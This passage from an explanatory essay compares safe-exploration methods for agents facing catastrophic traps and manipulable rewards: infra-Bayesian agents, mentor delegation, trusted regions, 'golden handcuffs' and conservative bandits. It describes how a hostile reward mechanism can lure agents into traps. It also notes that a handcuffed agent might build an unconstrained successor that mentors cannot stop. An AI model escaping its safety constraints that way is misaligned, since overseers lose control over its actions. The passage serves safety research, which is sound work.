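The infra-Bayesian agent does need risky worlds in its set, however, and Aryal and colleagues' comparison is uneven on this point. They gave the Bayesian agent a badly wrong prior but gave the infra-Bayesian agent a set that contained the truth. The corresponding error would be a set with no risky worlds. An agent with that set would value each arm at 0.3 + 0.4q and immediately choose the trap. A reward of −1,000 would be impossible in every world in its set, so it would be worse prepared for the catastrophe than a Bayesian agent with a 1% prior on risky worlds.

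Caution leads to losses for the same reason. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses like a Bayesian agent that is certain the world is risky, and the arm it settles on behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so it gets almost no evidence that the world is safe. A Bayesian agent with a 99% prior on the risky world would make the same mistake in mostly safe worlds. Aryal and colleagues do not report that combination, so their table shows the harm from an overconfident prior but not the loss from an overcautious one.

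### A lure with a trap behind it

Catastrophes in the trap bandit happen by chance, but the argument about untrusted rewards concerns a mechanism that can choose when they happen. Such a mechanism, facing the greedy Bayesian agent with the 1% prior, could let the better-looking arm give an average reward of 0.7 for 99 rounds and then give −1,000 in the last round.

By round 100 the agent has collected about 69, and the uneventful pulls have lowered its estimate of the probability that the world is risky from 1% to about 0.4%. The catastrophe comes when the agent is most confident that the world is safe. The agent ends the run with about −931, compared with an average of 30 for an agent that stayed on the other arm. In the interval bandit, the greedy agent left arm 1 in time because its average reward fell gradually, but here the average doesn't fall before the catastrophe.

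When losses are irreversible, a learner lured by an attractive arm can end up far below the maximin guarantee. Refusing that arm from the start prevents this. An infra-Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which will refuse it, because no run of good rewards removes the risky world from the set of worlds the agent considers possible.

But the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit must use rewards to learn which arm is the trap. An opponent can mislead it by giving generous rewards on the harmless arm, which the agent will then take for the trap, or by withholding rewards on the trap arm. After five unrewarded pulls of the trap arm, the agent gives it only about a 1% chance of being the arm with higher rewards and keeps pulling it, with the catastrophe still to come. An agent that allowed for such manipulation could no longer tell from the rewards which arm was harmless. Both arms would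 have the same worst case, so maximin would give it no reason to prefer either.

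## How an agent can learn without falling into traps

An agent that relies only on its own trials cannot identify a dangerous arm until that arm has done some damage. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) study how well such an agent can do in a bandit where every pull is either safe or unsafe. Their simplest rule drops an arm after its first unsafe result. An arm that is unsafe once in 100 pulls lasts 100 pulls on average, so the agent makes only a limited number of dangerous pulls. But the agent drops an arm only after it has caused harm, which is too late if the harm is permanent.

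To avoid the first catastrophe as well, the agent needs information that does not come from trying the arms. For example, designers can give the agent advance estimates of danger or a mentor to ask.

### Checking an arm before using it

In an adversarial bandit with catastrophes, an opponent sets each arm's reward R, between 0 and 1, and its chance C of causing a catastrophe. The opponent can change both in every round and knows the probabilities with which the agent is about to choose, but not the choice itself. An arm is worth

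R − C/τ,

where τ is the chance of catastrophe that cancels out a reward of 1. At least one arm never causes a catastrophe.

After choosing an arm, the agent can check it instead of using it. A check reveals R and C without risk, but the agent earns nothing that round. If the agent uses the arm, it gets the payoff without observing it. In practice, a check might be a simulation or a review by a person.

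The agent also needs estimates of how often to check each arm. The ideal probability is C/(zτ), or 1 if that is smaller, where z is the largest expected penalty the agent may risk in one round. The estimates must never be too low, but they can be too high, within a constant factor overall. If τ is 1 in 10 billion and z is 10, the agent must check an arm with a 1 in 2 billion chance of catastrophe at least half the time, and an arm with a chance of 1 in a billion or more every time. It therefore never uses an arm whose risk is 1 in a billion or more. Over a million rounds, its total chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 1,000, however attractive the opponent makes the rewards.

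Exp3 uses the results of the checks to learn which arms are worth choosing. Its regret would ordinarily grow in proportion to the penalty for a catastrophe, which is 10 billion here. But Exp3 can cap the penalty at z, because the agent always checks the most dangerous arms and so never incurs their full penalty. With suitable settings, regret against the best fixed arm and the number of checks then both grow at most like T^(5/6), regardless of the penalty. A million rounds would need about 100,000 checks, ignoring constants. The risk-free arm keeps this number down, because Exp3 has to do nearly as well as that arm and so cannot keep choosing arms that always need checking.

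Both inputs are hard to obtain. A self-driving car in traffic may have no risk-free arm, since stopping can also cause a crash. Estimating the risk of rare catastrophes well takes a lot of data, and if the estimate for one arm is too low, the agent loses its protection against that arm.

### Delegating to a mentor

A mentor can pass on knowledge that nobody has managed to write down as numbers. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to a mentor and watch what the mentor does. The mentor must never take an action that is a trap, and in every state must have at least some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. The agent also needs a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

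1. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it asks whether the mentor would ever take that action. If the answer is yes under every remaining hypothesis, it acts.
3. Otherwise, it delegates the decision.
4. It updates its probabilities after every round and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

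No algorithm can solve the earlier example, where either action a or action b is fatal, without help, but an agent with a mentor can solve it with one request. The agent has two hypotheses: either b is fatal and the mentor always takes a, or a is fatal and the mentor always takes b. Neither action passes the test under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates to the mentor. If the mentor takes a, the agent rules out the hypothesis that a is fatal and takes a from then on without asking again.

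Kosoy proves bounds on regret and on the number of delegations. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on delegations grows only tenfold and the bound on average regret per round falls tenfold. The agent can also outperform its mentor. For example, in a bandit without traps, a mentor who chooses at random meets both conditions, and the agent still learns to pull the best arm.

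The model does not include a hostile reward mechanism, because the agent knows the reward of every state from the start. The model also depends heavily on the mentor. If the mentor took a fatal action even once in a thousand times, the agent would classify that action as safe. Even with a perfect mentor, a small risk remains, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis after misleading observations.

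### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

In their 2024 work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over between similar situations, instead of using hypotheses about the environment. If the mentor recommended an action in one situation, taking the same action in a situation at distance d from it adds at most Ld to the chance of catastrophe, where L is a constant.

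This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other has a chance of catastrophe that rises from 0 at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in its middle, or 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent faces a million random situations and asks the mentor about 1,000 of them. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then at most about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would avoid it with certainty.

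Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Their agent uses Hedge, an algorithm that keeps a weight for each candidate policy, much as Exp3 does for each arm. In each round:

- With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
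- Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has already recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it.
- If there is no such precedent, it asks the mentor.

Hedge keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. If a single feature describes every situation and L is 1, the agent makes roughly 100 mistakes in a million rounds. Each mistake adds at most about 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This total shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

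The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but only slightly more slowly when situations have many features. With n features and T rounds, the bound on questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds, that is about 100,000 questions with one feature and 720,000 with ten.

This agent never observes rewards, so nobody can use them to steer it. The guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, even one that an opponent adapts to the agent's behaviour. However, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe.

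In 2025, Plaut and colleagues added the goal of earning reward in an environment with traps. They measure regret against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent's regret includes everything it loses after falling into a trap. Forgiving kinds of regret ignore such earlier mistakes. They prove that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the 2024 model also earns nearly as much as the mentor here, without changes. The agent's average regret and its rate of asking for help both tend to zero, even if it never sees the same state twice.

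Kosoy's theorem requires a finite number of states, so in a long enough game the agent could ask for help in every state. Plaut and colleagues remove that limit, but their agent imitates its mentor and isn't guaranteed to do better. Their regret bound also gets worse with more features. With n features, it grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T rounds. For a million rounds, that is about 0.03 per round with one feature and 0.53 with ten, again ignoring constants.

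### Doing nothing in unfamiliar situations

Some systems that need a mentor may not have one. Liaw and Plaut's agent, which can either act or do nothing, has no mentor but starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. Each situation is a point in n-dimensional space, and the origin is a completely familiar situation. The reward for acting is positive at the origin and changes by at most L per unit of distance, so at distance d from the origin it cannot be lower than −Ld.

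The agent uses this limit to define a trusted region, a ball around the origin with radius ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. If L is 1, a single action inside the region can lose at most about 14, apart from random noise. The agent never acts outside the region, no matter how good its rewards have been.

Inside this region, the agent explores fairly boldly. It divides the region into small cubes and records the average reward for acting in each. It keeps acting in a cube until the average is so low that neither chance nor variation within the cube could plausibly explain it, and then never acts there again.

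Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T).

The first term is mainly the loss from testing cubes, and the second is the reward the agent misses by doing nothing far from the origin. Average regret tends to zero for any fixed distribution of situations, but may do so very slowly. With one dimension and all constants equal to 1, the first term is about 1.9 per round over a million rounds, which is no guarantee if acting never loses more than 1. Over a billion rounds, it is 0.43.

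The proof assumes that situations are independent draws from one distribution and that the average reward for acting in a given situation never changes. A hostile mechanism could violate this by giving high rewards in a cube for a while and then low ones, and the agent would keep acting there until the average fell far enough. The mechanism could also give low rewards at first so that the agent permanently stops acting in a useful cube. But it could not get the agent to act outside the trusted region. As long as the reward function satisfies the distance limit in every round, the mechanism also could not make a single action inside the region lose more than about 14.

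### Golden handcuffs

High rewards usually make a learner more willing to do whatever produced them. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that becomes more reluctant to try anything new when its rewards are high. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, which it has never received.

Let L be 999, and suppose the agent earns 0.9 per round. A new scheme would give it −999 per round forever with probability p, and 1 per round forever otherwise. The scheme's expected reward is 1 − 1,000p per round, so the agent tries it only if p is below 1 in 10,000. If the agent already earns 0.99 per round, p has to be below 1 in 100,000. The better its rewards have been, the less it can gain from a change and the more certain it has to be that the change is safe.

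The agent also needs one or more trusted mentors, who can be people or other AI systems. At each step t:

1. It calculates the value of its best plan, which is the expected discounted average of future rewards. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a number of steps that grows slowly with t. This is the agent's only deliberate exploration.
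3. At all other times, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

If L is 999, the value of the best plan must fall to −1 once the agent assigns a 1 in 500 chance to getting −999 permanently, since 1 − 1,000/500 = −1.

The capability theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of its mentors. It assumes that the prior gives the true environment positive weight and that true rewards are never negative. The gap at each step is the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's, counting only mentors that the agent samples with at least some fixed probability. Under these assumptions, the expected sum of the squared gaps over T steps is at most of order T^(2/3) · ln T. The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best mentor, or better, in all but a shrinking share of steps.

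The agent relies on its mentors less and less, but this takes a long time. If γ is the factor by which it discounts each later reward, the expected number of steps with a value of −1 or lower is at most

(L/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/w).

For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), this is about 6.9 million steps. Exploration also takes time. With the same γ, mentors would still be exploring about a quarter of the time at step one billion and about 4% of the time at step one trillion.

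The safety theorem uses a measure of novelty called stopping probability. Imagine a program made of random bits that reads the history of everything the agent has done and observed. The stopping probability of a moment is the chance that the program halts exactly there. It is high for moments that a short program can pick out, such as the first time anyone opens a certain valve. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C with two properties:

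- If the stopping probability of the current history is at least C/(L + 1), the agent's predicted value is −1 or lower, so a mentor acts.
- Whenever the agent chooses its own action, the stopping probability of the history including that action is below C/(L + 1).

A corollary makes the result easier to apply. Let E be any event that a program of K bits can recognise. If L is at least 2^(K+c), where c is another constant, the agent's own choices never cause E until a mentor has caused it. For the valve, the proof works roughly as follows:

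1. Take any environment that fits the history, in which nobody has yet opened the valve.
2. Construct a second environment that behaves identically until someone opens the valve and gives −L forever afterwards.
3. Both environments fit the history equally well, so experience cannot change their relative odds.
4. The prior gives the second environment less weight, but only by a factor of about 2^(−K) times a constant.
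5. If L is large enough, even this small probability brings the value of opening the valve down to −1 or lower. The agent either takes another action or lets a mentor decide.

The proof holds whatever rewards the agent has received, so no lure can make the agent open the valve first. A lure can pass for a good arm because rewards are ambiguous. The same ambiguity protects this agent, because even years of high rewards don't rule out disaster as soon as someone opens the valve.

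Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the required L, so the guarantee works best for dangers that are simple to describe. The guarantee also weakens once mentors have caused the event. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for a first occurrence, the agent's own choices could cause the event from about the 37th occurrence onwards. The agent still maximises reward in familiar situations, so an opponent can lure it towards things its mentors have often done.

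Ebtekar and Cohen list several other limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers every computable environment. The agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, so it may never achieve anything its mentors cannot. The mentors have to remain safe in situations that other mentors have created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

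An earlier agent, described by Cohen and Hutter in 2020, is cautious because it assumes the worst among several models of the world, much as a maximin agent does. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, its safety bound is looser than their own agent's, and its performance guarantee covers only one mentor and gives no rate of improvement. Their agent maximises expected reward under a single prior, so an agent can be protected against lures without the maximin rule, though it still needs a prior that gives non-negligible probability to disasters it has not seen.

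### Staying close to a known policy

Often an acceptable policy already exists, such as a standard medical treatment, and the agent should not do much worse than this baseline while it looks for something better. Wu and colleagues' conservative bandits (2016) keep the agent's total reward above a fixed fraction of what the baseline would earn. Liaw and Plaut point out that such methods generally assume that the loss in any one round is limited and that the baseline exceeds the requirement by a known margin.

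*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) aims for a stricter guarantee that the agent's total shortfall from the baseline stays below a constant however long the game lasts, even when an adversary sets the rewards. If the baseline is a single arm, an agent with this guarantee can hardly ever try the other arms. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Lattimore that the agent's worst-case regret against those arms must then grow in proportion to T. They follow Müller and colleagues in requiring a baseline that pulls every arm with at least some probability δ, so that the agent also learns about the other arms while following the baseline.

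The agent combines the baseline with a learning algorithm whose regret is at most R. It starts by following the algorithm with probability 1/R and the baseline otherwise. When the agent's results show that the algorithm's choices would have beaten the baseline by more than about 2R, the agent doubles that probability and restarts the algorithm.

Gains from earlier phases offset the possible losses in later ones. In the first phase, the learner can fall behind the baseline by at most R, and the agent follows the learner 1/R of the time, so the agent's expected loss is at most 1. If the phase ends in a doubling, the agent has gained at least 1. In the second phase, the agent can lose at most 2, or gains at least 2 if the phase ends in a doubling. In the third, both limits are 4. By the fourth phase, where the agent can lose 8, it has already gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. It is therefore never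 expected to end more than about 1 behind the baseline.

With K arms, regret against the best fixed arm is of order √(T ln K/δ), ignoring further logarithmic factors. Hu and colleagues show that this is close to the best possible for an agent with such a small shortfall. The method also works when results arrive late, but the agent then waits for a larger lead before doubling, because the results it has not yet seen could include losses. In simulations with 100 arms and 50,000 rounds, the shortfall stayed bounded with and without delays.

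A lure can reduce this agent's total reward by at most a constant relative to the baseline, if the adversary fixes the rewards before the game and the agent observes them accurately. But the method does not protect against traps. Rewards must lie in a known range, and the baseline pulls every arm. If the baseline pulls a fatal arm with probability δ = 0.01 each round, it has a 63% chance of pulling that arm within 100 rounds.

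### What the reward mechanism must not control

| Method | Trusted input | Tolerance of hostile rewards | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial bandit with catastrophes | A risk-free arm, accurate checks and estimates of danger that are never too low | An opponent can set rewards and risks every round | Regret and checks of order T^(5/6), whatever the penalty |
| Kosoy | A mentor who avoids traps, a finite list of hypotheses and known rewards | Outside the model | Average regret tends to zero, with few delegations |
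| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | A mentor from a known class and advice that carries over between similar situations | Complete, because the agent never observes rewards | Nearly as safe as the mentor |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | The same | Rewards must follow fixed rules | Average reward approaches the mentor's |
| Liaw and Plaut | A safe way to do nothing, a familiar starting point and a limit on how fast rewards change | Only outside the trusted region, where the agent never acts | Average regret tends to zero |
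| Ebtekar and Cohen | Safe mentors and a very broad prior | Complete for events that are new and simple to describe | Never the first to cause such an event; nearly matches the best mentor |
| Hu and colleagues | A baseline that tries every arm | An adversary can set rewards in advance but not alter what the agent observes | Constant shortfall from the baseline and near-optimal regret |

Every method's protection depends on an input that the reward mechanism must not be able to change. Danger estimates or a baseline based on past rewards would be as easy to manipulate as the maximin agent's ranges would be if they were estimated from past rewards.

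Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered people by timing rewards, so an opponent might also steer a mentor who judges the arms by the same rewards as the agent. An agent that imitated the mentor would then be steered too, even if it never saw a reward itself.
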